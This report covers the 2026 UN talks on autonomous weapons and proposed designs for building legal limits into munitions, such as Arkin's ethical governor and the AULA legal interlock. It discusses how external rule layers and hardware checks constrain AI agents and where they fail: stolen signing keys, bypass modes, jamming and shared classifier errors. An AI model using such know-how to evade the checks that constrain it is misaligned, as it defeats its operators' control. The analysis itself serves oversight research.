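The group dropped the four words before the end of the week. On September 3, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of September 4. Four days later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil and Norway regretted that the report did not require weapons to be reliable, predictable or traceable.

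Norway and France also said that the report left out limits on changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Norway cited the requirement that a human authorise material changes to missions and targets. This omission is serious for interlocks, because a limit does little to constrain a weapon that can change it. The ICRC regretted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modification. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes.

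It is less clear what happened to the limits on targets, time and area. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep the details of paragraph 36 because they gave practical guidance on human control. After the adoption it said the report restated general rules without the specific operational guidance that developers and users need. Panama made a similar complaint. Norway said the report still contained some basic measures for keeping people in control, and no state at the preparatory meeting listed the limits on time and area among the losses. The group may have kept them in vaguer terms.

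States agreed on a description of the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under the US directive, by contrast, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on its makers' intentions. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to fit the Geneva description even if its owners always kept an operator in charge. The chair did not say whether the drone would still fit if an interlock disabled that mode.

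He also distinguished, as US policy does, between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets. A munition that searches a defined area for armoured vehicles therefore counts as autonomous in Geneva too.

### The case for a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty with two rules that the July draft lacked. One would restrict targets to military objectives by nature. The other would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a machine would have to recognise them. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

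Both rules would make interlocks easier to specify, but mistakes would still be possible. An armoured ambulance could match a profile for armoured vehicles, and a ban on targeting people would not protect the crew inside a tank or anyone standing next to it. The ICRC therefore proposes these rules in addition to the limits on time and area.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the March session that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. It regards a user's functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of that control. Later in the year, it said the draft addressed two core components of that control: users must adequately understand the system, and they must sufficiently limit its operation and effects. The campaign also wants a ban on weapons that target people, partly because biased data could make a weapon reproduce discrimination, for example by race or disability.

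The states that want a binding treaty give both legal and practical reasons. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned that different national interpretations could undermine international law. New Zealand said that a treaty would create common obligations and strengthen compliance. Mexico argued that technology was moving too fast for another cycle of discussion. Norway also wanted a treaty, but would have let negotiators combine binding rules with practical guidelines.

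The number of states supporting negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 at the start of the March session to over 70 by the end of the week, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. In November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a higher count.

### Why Russia and the United States object

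Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but it told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the form and method of that control. In its view, existing law already applies in full and there is no convincing case for new restrictions, especially since these weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. Russia also objected to the four terms that included "predictability" and "explainability" because nobody had explained what they meant in practice. This objection was reasonable for "explainability", which could mean anything from a simple log to a full account of how a neural network works. Russia said it was willing to define the terms, but the group removed them.

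According to the Lieber Institute, the United States repeatedly argues that existing law already requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard of control could put a military at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. It also argues that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable without a new rule. The US delegation opposed the draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, too, because it considered the ban unclear and a duplication of existing prohibitions.

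The argument against a fixed standard is strong when the proposal is for a person to approve every shot, but much weaker against the measures in the December draft, which did not specify how large an area a weapon may operate in or for how long. A state could set a two-minute limit for one weapon and a two-hour limit for another and still comply with the draft. US policy also calls for weapons that finish their engagements within the time and area their commanders intend, so the disagreement seems to be more about accepting an international obligation than about the engineering.

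Other states have more practical doubts about a treaty. Singapore said that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons did not join. India worried about stigmatising new technology and wanted time to discuss how states were applying what they had already agreed. Singapore's point is hard to answer. The consensus rule keeps Russia and the United States in the talks but also lets either of them remove a measure that nearly every other state supports.

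### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could not decide its own future, so that question went to the convention's Review Conference, which opened on November 16. Supporters of a treaty entered the conference with a large majority. On October 29, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

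States were considering two proposals for a treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol would add to the convention and bind the states that joined it. The convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

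Neither proposal passed. The talks ran through the final night and broke down just before 5am on Saturday, November 21, after Russian objections, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference instead adopted a weaker mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without settling whether it will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

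The drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The result was a minimal consensus, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), on international lawyer Andreas Ziegler's website. It goes slightly further than the extension of the old mandate that Brazil and Ireland had said they would not accept, because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than just its elements. But any state that objects to the draft in 2028, or to making it binding, can still block it.

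### Whether limits set before launch are enough

A commander who understands the munition and has recent reconnaissance of the target area could plausibly meet the US standard, even if the communications link then fails. It is unclear from the known Geneva wording whether this is sufficient control.

Several states would probably accept limits set in advance as a form of human control. Italy told the preparatory meeting that, under the adopted report, people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and setting limits in advance is an obvious form of indirect control. Hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also read the paragraph on control, as it then stood, as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised.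 Its interpretation does not bind other states.

Even the campaigners' position leaves some room for control before launch. Stop Killer Robots named two components, understanding a weapon and limiting its operation, and a commander can do both without being able to contact the weapon afterwards. The campaign would presumably want much tighter limits than 100 square kilometres and two hours. According to the United Nations transcript, Maat for Peace, another organisation at the September meeting, took a stricter view and wanted people to remain able to intervene immediately and disable a weapon. The munition could not meet that requirement without a communications link.

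Both sides can cite the December draft. Supporters of control before launch can point out that commanders and engineers could put every limit on operations in place beforehand, and that a timer could satisfy the measure on deactivation. Opponents can reply that the measures follow the words "inter alia" (among other things), so completing the list does not prove that control is sufficient. The draft also requires control to ensure compliance with the rule on precautions, which includes calling off an attack when circumstances change, and nobody could do that in the ceasefire case.

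"Context-appropriate" is probably best read to mean that limits set in advance can be enough in some settings, such as a short operation against warships in empty sea, but not everywhere. No version of the text gives engineers or commanders a way to tell which settings qualify. States could help by writing tests for how old the reconnaissance may be, how quickly civilians could enter the area and how often the target profile is wrong. They could do this without choosing one maximum area or duration for every weapon.

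Software updates raise a related problem, because a commander might approve a munition's limits based on tests its makers ran before the latest update. The United States and France both said in September that the group needed to work more on reviewing modified weapons. Until it does, two states could accept the same box and two-hour limit but disagree about whether an updated munition is still the one that people approved.

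## Designs that build targeting rules into the weapon

US policy and the Geneva drafts call for limits on autonomous weapons but leave engineers to work out how to build those limits into the weapons. Researchers have been publishing designs since at least 2009. Most put a check between the software that proposes a strike and the mechanism that carries it out. They differ mainly in who writes the rules and in what the machine does when the rules don't settle a case. Few have gone beyond written proposals, and the best known, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", ran only in simulation.

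### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a robot in which one part of the software plans the mission and proposes attacks. A separate module, the governor, intercepts each proposal before it reaches the weapon. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

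People write the rules beforehand as constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form, which the machine evaluates, and a text description. Some constraints forbid an attack, such as one on a protected building, while others oblige the robot to attack, such as when its orders name a type of target. The governor software permits a strike only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it, so a robot without relevant orders holds fire. The software also estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce it.

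When the governor blocks a strike, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. It also warns the operator that the proposed strike may have broken a rule. Under jamming, the operator of the loitering munition in the earlier example would not receive this warning, though the planning software would still be notified. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) added a companion prototype that advises the operator about responsibility before the mission begins.

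The team demonstrated the governor on simulated drone missions. One was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces held fire on suspected Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The simulated drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because of the location. The test shows that the software applies the rule once it has the right facts, but not that a drone's camera could tell a funeral from a military parade. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on weapons with built-in limits, cites work from 2020 that favoured ethical governors but found several technical problems still unsolved.

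### A switch that can also start an attack

Arkin had called his governor a bottleneck. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, warned that it could block legitimate attacks and make a weapon useless to a military. Musandu instead proposed a "codified key safety switch", in which the target's characteristics act as the key that unlocks the weapon.

Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a new key. The key's labelled segments record the time, the target's features, whether the target is hostile, friendly or neutral, whether it is a combatant, what else is nearby, and how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left. The weapon then compares the key with 14 switching rules. One forbids attacks that would break the law or the rules of engagement, and another blocks an attack if the key contains errors, perhaps because a sensor has failed. If nothing forbids an attack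 but nobody has programmed it in advance, a rule gives a human operator the option to carry it out. Other rules cover a target that surrenders, enemy capture of the weapon, and a ceasefire timetable.

If more than one rule responds to the same key, the weapon cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for a new key. This is sensible because the weapon holds fire until the conflict is resolved.

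Some of the rules, though, trigger attacks. One makes the weapon strike back at an aggressor or its "supporting structures". The "Gotcha" rule makes it attack a target that it has learned, by watching it, to regard as hostile. Musandu also wrote that weapons should use unsupervised learning (software finding patterns without labelled examples) only to restrain or inspect proposed attacks. The Gotcha rule is consistent with that limit only if it relies on another kind of learning, which Musandu did not specify. Almost everything in this design depends on the label "hostile", but the design includes no method for assigning that label correctly. Musandu left military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation to the people who deploy the weapon. He published no code or tests.

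### Recognising only what the law protects

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much narrower role for the machine. Their weapon would check for people and things that the law protects, such as a person who is surrendering or a vehicle marked with a red cross, and would not strike them even if ordered to. People would remain responsible for every other part of the decision, including judging whether the attack is lawful.

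A check that calls off a strike when software detects a red cross can only prevent strikes. If the software misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the check. If it detects one that isn't there, the weapon fails to strike a legitimate target. An engineer could therefore add the check to a munition without giving the munition any new power to attack, and it might save a clearly marked armoured ambulance.

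This check cannot identify most civilians as protected, because they carry no protective symbol. The law protects a family in an unmarked van as much as an ambulance crew, but the van has no marking for the software to recognise. Arkin's governor allows an attack only if there is a reason to fire, whereas this check allows any attack it finds no reason to stop. It works best in addition to a tight target profile and is a poor substitute for one. An enemy could also defeat the check by illegally painting red crosses on its tanks.

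### A commander's targeting cycle in software

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, sketches a system that would apply all the main legal tests itself. The hypothetical system follows in software the same targeting cycle as US and NATO commanders, who analyse their goals, study possible targets, compare weapons, assign one, carry out the attack and assess the result.

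It would first generate a set of possible attacks and predict the results of each, with probabilities. It would then score each attack for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). To produce the scores, people would rate sample outcomes by hand and a statistical model would learn to imitate them. The commander's goals would enter as minimum scores that an attack has to reach. After that, the system would put every option through explicit tests:

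- **Proportionality:** an attack is legal only if IH ÷ MA is no greater than a threshold, p.
- **Minimising harm:** among the available attacks, the system prefers the one with the lowest IH ÷ MA.
- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer about the same military advantage, the system selects the one that endangers civilians less.
- **Treaties:** the system rejects any attack that uses a prohibited weapon.

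Suppose the munition finds a tank beside an apartment block and p is 0.5. Striking now has a military advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 6. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.6, which exceeds p, so the system rejects the strike. Waiting for the tank to drive away reduces the advantage to 8 and the harm to 1. The ratio is then 0.125, so the system accepts the later strike.

The calculation is simple because people have already done the hard part, which is choosing the numbers. The researchers acknowledge that commanders do not put figures on either quantity and that lawyers often describe these assessments as subjective. They give no value for p. The formulas also change the law slightly. An attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 40 has a ratio of 0.1, so the system would choose it over the one above, even though it does four times the harm. Commanders may legally weigh military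 advantage when they decide which precautions are feasible, but the law does not require them to pick the lowest ratio. The formula for choosing between targets contains a more obvious error. Read literally, it selects whichever target comes second if the two differ in military value. A programmer would probably catch this, but it shows how easily a legal rule can change when someone turns it into code.

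The design's best feature is that it separates perception from the legal tests. Neural networks, which are hard to inspect, could predict and score the outcomes, while ordinary logic applied the tests. An investigator could then see which tests an attack had passed or failed, though not necessarily why the network gave the apartment block a 6.

Kwik and colleagues call their design deliberately optimistic and concede that some parts, such as one that distinguishes combatants from civilians, may be very difficult to build. They have not tested it, but they propose that testers measure the perception software's accuracy statistically for each intended use, and that lawyers and engineers formally verify the legal tests.

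### Decisions that commanders record in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts with the commander rather than the software. It proposes an "advance control directive" for commanders whose weapons act too quickly, too slowly or in too large a number for anyone to follow. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out which treatments to give if they later become unable to decide.

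Before writing a directive, commanders would get to know the system through its development, training exercises, trials and simulations. A simulator could slow down a very fast engagement to give them time to think about each choice, or speed up a long, mostly uneventful underwater surveillance mission to keep them alert to the choices that mattered. For a swarm, testers could run many simulations to show commanders how widely the results varied. The commanders would then decide what the system may do, with expert advice and no time pressure. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the weapon's actions with the directive.

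Devitt's proposed method explains what should happen before launch better than the engineers' designs do, since most of those assume that somebody has written good rules. But a directive cannot restrain a weapon until an engineer turns it into code, and Devitt does not set the legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits that a particular weapon would need. The comparison with medical care directives is also weak in unforeseen cases, where a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted but the munition has only the coded directive.

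Two recent projects encode targeting rules in very different ways. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement, written in English, for guarding a checkpoint, and uses a second model to check the decisions against them. Under these rules, the system may not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, must keep monitoring defensively if the intent is ambiguous, and may not let an operator's instructions override the rules. A lawyer can read the rules easily, but the software has to interpret "hostile intent" every time.

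*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers autonomous systems in general, translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model of the states a machine can be in. Separate software then steers the machine away from the states the rules forbid. This approach is more precise, but someone has to decide what each rule means before the machine runs.

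### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose keeping both the English and the code. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November, is the most detailed of these designs. They intend it for all kinds of AI agents, including ones that make payments for banks, and devote one part of a long paper to defence. AULA's central component is a "legal interlock", which compares each proposed act with the rules, then permits or blocks it.

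The military would first register the weapon, naming the defence department as the legal person responsible for it and creating a cryptographic record of the weapon's identity and software state. Before each check, the interlock confirms that the running system still matches this record. If engineers have changed the software without authorisation, the mismatch can trigger the withdrawal of the weapon's authority to act. This would help with the problem of software updates raised in Geneva, because reviewers would know that the munition was no longer the one they had approved. They would still have to find out whether the change mattered.

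A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual format for a military order and attaches code to its paragraphs. Each piece of code states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. Staff attach code to the rules of engagement and the commander's intent in the same way, and a legal officer reviews them. When an officer approves the plan, the system records that officer as the person who set its limits.

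The code can differ in meaning from the text beside it. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, the text requires an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code makes it call home five times a day for instructions about buying cinema tickets and buy none if nobody answers. In the munition's plan, the text might read "take all feasible precautions to protect civilians", while the code blocks strikes within 500 metres of a listed site.

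This design answers the common objection that nobody can write "feasible" or "reasonable" as code, because the planner no longer has to. But a strike can satisfy the code and still break the order. While the weapon is operating, the code determines whether a strike is allowed. The order's text normally prevails in a later dispute, which may help a court but comes too late to protect people near the target.

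Planners can reduce the gap by adding an evaluator (a person, an AI model or both) that compares each proposed act with the text. If a munition's communications were jammed, the evaluator would have to be a model on board, and the plan would then depend on how that model interprets "feasible".

The interlock returns one of four verdicts:

- **Allow:** the act goes ahead.
- **Deny:** the interlock blocks the act.
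- **Escalate:** a named person decides, either because the rules don't settle the case or because they reserve it for a person.
- **Forward:** the case goes to the "control plane", a system elsewhere that holds the current rules and the weapon's legal status, because the interlock lacks some information it needs.

When a person approves an escalated act, the interlock permits only the act described in the request. For example, an officer who approves a strike on one tank has not approved a strike on the next. The system may also include software that learns from the officer's past answers. This software can block an act or request another approval, but it cannot change "deny" to "allow".

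The same principle applies to swarms. A drone that directs others can pass on all or part of its own authority but cannot add to it, so every drone stays inside the commander's box. AULA also provides for a limit on the swarm's total strikes, but drones that have lost contact with each other could not keep a shared count.

### Rules on a chip when the link is lost

AULA puts some of the rules on a dedicated chip inside the munition, so that the chip can apply them even when the munition cannot reach headquarters. The control plane sends these rules in a signed package before launch, and a "deny" verdict takes effect in the hardware.

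The only worked military example is a fictional exercise in which an unarmed search and rescue drone flies over mountains. The chip tests each manoeuvre against four rules and refuses any that breaks them. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of the results, and the control plane applies two more rules to it. If somebody cancelled the mission while the link was down, the cancellation now reaches the drone and stops it. Blycha and colleagues leave the use of AULA in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

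Moving from a rescue drone to the munition is a large step. A late check is tolerable when a drone has only flown somewhere it shouldn't have, but useless after a strike. A rescue drone also returns with its records, whereas a loitering munition destroys itself and the chip. Unless the munition transmitted the results of its last checks before impact, investigators would have only the plan.

While the weapon is out of contact, it has authority to strike only within the limits on area, time and target type that the plan sets. In the earlier ceasefire case, jamming would also block the order withdrawing that authority, so the chip would keep permitting strikes until the two hours ended.

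A planner could shorten that period with a call-home rule, which lets the weapon attack only while it keeps regular contact with headquarters. If the rule allowed 15 minutes of silence, the munition would stop attacking 15 minutes after its last contact. But an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, as with any weapon that holds fire when contact fails.

It is also unclear what a disconnected chip should do with a case it would normally escalate or forward. The cinema-ticket rule suggests that the safe answer is to do nothing if nobody replies. Blycha and colleagues do not make this a general rule for weapons, and they list the behaviour of a disconnected interlock among the matters that still need formal treatment.

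### Verdicts from several officers' interlocks

For some types of engagement, a military could require more than one "allow" verdict, for instance from a commander's interlock and a legal officer's. Each interlock holds a share of a cryptographic credential and contributes it only after its own verdict is "allow". The weapon can act only when enough interlocks have contributed their shares. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bank that requires two signatures on a large payment.

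The comparison is misleading because people who sign a cheque can see the amount and the name on it. An officer's interlock is software that applies rules the officer approved earlier. Unless those rules escalate the case to the officer, the officer makes no decision about the particular strike and may be asleep when the interlock allows it. A record that two interlocks allowed a strike could easily lead an inquiry to believe that two people had considered it.

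The arrangement is still useful for security because different people administer the interlocks, so an intruder who takes over only one cannot authorise force. A second set of rules might also catch a mistake in the first if the officers wrote them independently. But if both sets relied on the same target profile and list of protected sites, both interlocks would allow the same wrong strike. It is also unclear how the shares would reach a weapon that has lost contact. Jamming prevents the strike if the officers' interlocks are at headquarters, but if both are on board, the enemy or an intruder may be able to reach them together.

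### The munition under AULA

Suppose the commander's staff use AULA for the munition. Their plan keeps the earlier box, two-hour limit and list of protected sites, and forbids strikes within 500 metres of a listed site. The target software gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the profile. The plan allows a strike at 0.9 or above, escalates scores from 0.7 up to 0.9, and denies a strike below 0.7. An unanswered escalation counts as a denial, and the plan has no call-home rule. An officer approves the plan, the chip receives the rules, and jamming cuts the link ten minutes after launch.

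The munition can strike only once, so each row below is a separate version of the flight.

| What the munition finds | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A tank in open ground, score 0.95 | Allow | It strikes the tank |
| The same tank, 200 metres outside the box | Deny | It holds fire |
| A tank 300 metres from the listed hospital | Deny | It holds fire |
| A vehicle under camouflage netting, score 0.8 | Escalate | Nobody can answer, so it holds fire |
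| An armoured ambulance, score 0.93 | Allow | It strikes a protected vehicle |
| A tank beside a clinic that opened last week | Allow | It strikes next to the clinic |
| A tank 90 minutes after launch, 50 minutes into a ceasefire | Allow | It breaks the ceasefire |
| A tank two hours and one minute after launch | Deny | Its authority has lapsed |

The interlock works correctly in every row, including the three with terrible results. It allows the strike on the ambulance because the profile is too loose. Scholz and Galliott's check might have saved the ambulance if its red cross had been visible from the air. The interlock allows the strike beside the clinic because nobody updated the list, and only a person who knew about the clinic could have protected it. A call-home rule would have prevented the strike during the ceasefire, but it would also have grounded the munition in the first row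 if the jamming had lasted long enough.

AULA would make it easier to find out who was responsible. The record identifies the version of the rules, the verdict and the officer who approved the plan. In the clinic case, an inquiry could ask that officer when the staff had last checked the list. If the record survives, this is an advantage over a weapon whose limits exist only in a briefing.

### What AULA leaves to people

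Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the design has limits in war. The commander and the legal officer must still judge distinction and proportionality, though an evaluator can inform their judgments. A weapon with an interlock still needs the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. They also warn that poorly drafted rules can do more harm than they prevent. If an officer approves a request without thinking, AULA records the approval but does not prevent it.

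These limits are hard to reconcile with their claim that AULA applies the commander's judgment to each engagement "at the speed of the system". If the link is down, the commander can only have judged proportionality before launch, when nobody had yet seen the vehicle or its surroundings. At the moment of the strike, the chip applies a distance, a time and a score. Whether applying these still counts as applying the commander's judgment is a philosophical question that engineering cannot settle.

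The authors also have a financial interest in the design. Two companies have filed provisional patent applications in Australia and the United States covering the architecture and related hardware, and most of the authors work for one of those companies. The authors disclose this interest. It makes independent testing more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the design.

### How much testing the designs have had

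AULA's developers are still running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents do under AULA with the harm they do under existing controls. They have not yet published the results, including how much delay the interlock adds to each act. They also acknowledge that the claim that AULA prevents certain failures "by construction" still needs a formal specification.

Blycha and colleagues argue that rules outside an AI model can control its behaviour, citing two Australian studies of chatbots that advise the public about government services. In one, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules between the user and four leading models, which improved all four across about 12,600 scored answers. In the other, a simpler version of the layer made ten models behave much more alike, narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage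 points.

These results support the general idea that an institution can write its rules once and apply them to whichever model it uses. They provide little evidence about weapons, because the rules governed written answers to single questions. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino also excluded highly autonomous systems from their recommendations. In addition, a chatbot receives its question as text, whereas the munition has to identify what its sensors detect.

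The ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could eventually allow a fairer comparison. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme is developing benchmarks, not an interlock. The original call for proposals also asked for a prototype system to run the evaluations.

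DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024 (DARPA, 2024). One, worth $8 million, went to the company COVAR, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Another team combines Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A third combines Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to Arizona State's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

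As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the programme. A useful benchmark would test several of these designs on the same scenes, such as an ambulance among troop carriers or a tank near an unlisted clinic, and count each design's wrongful strikes and missed legitimate targets. It would also need to vary who wrote the rules and how long they had, because the worst mistakes in the munition's case were in the plan before takeoff.

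## What a hardware check can guarantee, and what it takes on trust

A commander who relies on an interlock needs it to hold every time. In the 1970s, computer-security engineers worked out the conditions a check must meet to be that reliable, and a small piece of hardware can come close to meeting them. A munition can therefore very reliably apply a rule about a clock or a stored number. But the check can only act on what the sensors and recognition software report, and recent tests show that this software often fails in unfamiliar places.

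### Three conditions for a check that always holds

A panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Its report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the computer always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, lists the same three conditions.

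It is hard to ensure that a check always runs. The panel cited a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. A munition would have the same flaw if it had a maintenance mode that skipped the geographic limits, or a second circuit that could set off the warhead. Hardware helps because an engineer can run the only firing wire through the interlock, and no software fault can create another wire. The engineer still has to decide which actions to block. A loitering munition with a locked warhead can crash into somebody at high speed, so the interlock may have to control the dive as well.

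A hardware check is also harder to tamper with. Software rules often share a processor and memory with the program they restrain, so a bug or intruder in one can corrupt the other. A separate chip with its own memory can reject any change that lacks a valid cryptographic signature.

The panel complained that the Honeywell operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to analyse completely. A check on a deadline or a boundary could be tiny by comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed security block that would check a licence with fewer than 40,000 transistors, on an AI chip that has 80 billion. Engineers could plausibly prove that a circuit of that size follows its design. For a large neural network, they mostly have to rely on testing, which is weaker. The panel noted that when a team of experts tries and fails to break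 into a system, its security is still unknown.

Because nobody can alter the chip, correcting a wrong rule in its permanent memory means recalling every munition and replacing the chip. A more practical design makes only the checking logic permanent and lets authorised staff load the box, the deadline and the list of protected sites before each launch, as AULA does. Staff can then add a new clinic in minutes. But anyone who steals the signing key can load a bad list, and the chip will apply it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that commercial developers often correct errors with updates after release, which may be difficult in military settings. A munition that has lost its link cannot receive updates at all.

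The panel openly assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that other measures protected the equipment and communications, and that the hardware worked. For the munition, this means that the officer's code really came from the officer and that nobody swapped the chip in the depot. A weapon also needs accurate information about the world outside it, which the reference monitor does not provide.

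### Clocks, positions and labels

The two-hour limit is the easiest to enforce. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a second in that time, and an enemy cannot change it by radio if the chip keeps its own time instead of taking it from satellites.

Enforcing the 10 km by 10 km box depends on knowing the munition's position, which drones commonly get from satellite navigation. An enemy can jam those signals or broadcast false ones. Motion sensors on board can estimate the position without satellites, but their error grows during the flight. If the position is known to be uncertain by up to 300 metres, the interlock can allow for this by blocking strikes within 300 metres of the boundary and widening the 500-metre zone around the hospital to 800 metres. These margins fail if the munition accepts false signals as genuine, because the estimated error stays small while the real error grows.

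No sensor directly measures whether something is an armoured vehicle. A camera or radar produces an image, and a classifier (software that has learned from labelled examples) turns the image into a label and a score. The interlock therefore applies its rule to the label, whether or not the label is correct. When the armoured ambulance scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.9, the chip compared the two numbers correctly and allowed the strike, and better hardware would not have changed the result. Engineers could put the classifier on the protected chip too, which would make it harder for an enemy to alter, but it would still be too complex for anyone to analyse completely.

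### How often a passing object is a lawful target

Even a classifier with a low error rate can approve mostly wrong targets if lawful ones are rare. In an invented example, the munition's sensors examine 1,000 objects in the box, 10 of which are lawful targets. The classifier passes 95% of the lawful targets and 2% of everything else, so on average 9.5 lawful targets and 19.8 other objects pass. If the munition strikes one of these at random, it has only about a 32% chance of hitting a lawful target. Its maker could still truthfully advertise the classifier as 98% accurate, because it is right about 98% of all the objects it examines.

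A second check can help enormously or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes:

| Invented case | Lawful targets that pass | Other objects that pass | Lawful share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Two checks with identical errors | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| One check, but 500 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets | 475 | 10 | 98% |

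The last row might describe a tank formation in empty desert. The classifier is no more accurate there, but it has far fewer chances to make the dangerous mistake. This is a strong argument for tight limits on place and time, which a small chip can enforce much more reliably than it can enforce a rule on targets.

The maker could instead try to improve the single classifier. To raise the lawful share from 32% to 95%, the classifier would have to wrongly pass only about one object in 2,000, down from one in 50. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need to show it about 6,000 objects that are not lawful targets without a single mistake, and those objects would have to resemble the ones in the box. For extremely rare failures, the number of tests needed becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical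 Software Reliability*, that statistical testing cannot establish that software is reliable enough for people's lives to depend on it. Commanders can also demand a higher score before a strike, but the weapon would then miss more targets, and that choice is partly a matter of judgment.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Engineers were testing whether separate programs fail independently long before neural networks were common. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared programs that 27 people had written separately from the same specification, each to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

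Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases and found 429 cases in which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the errors were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

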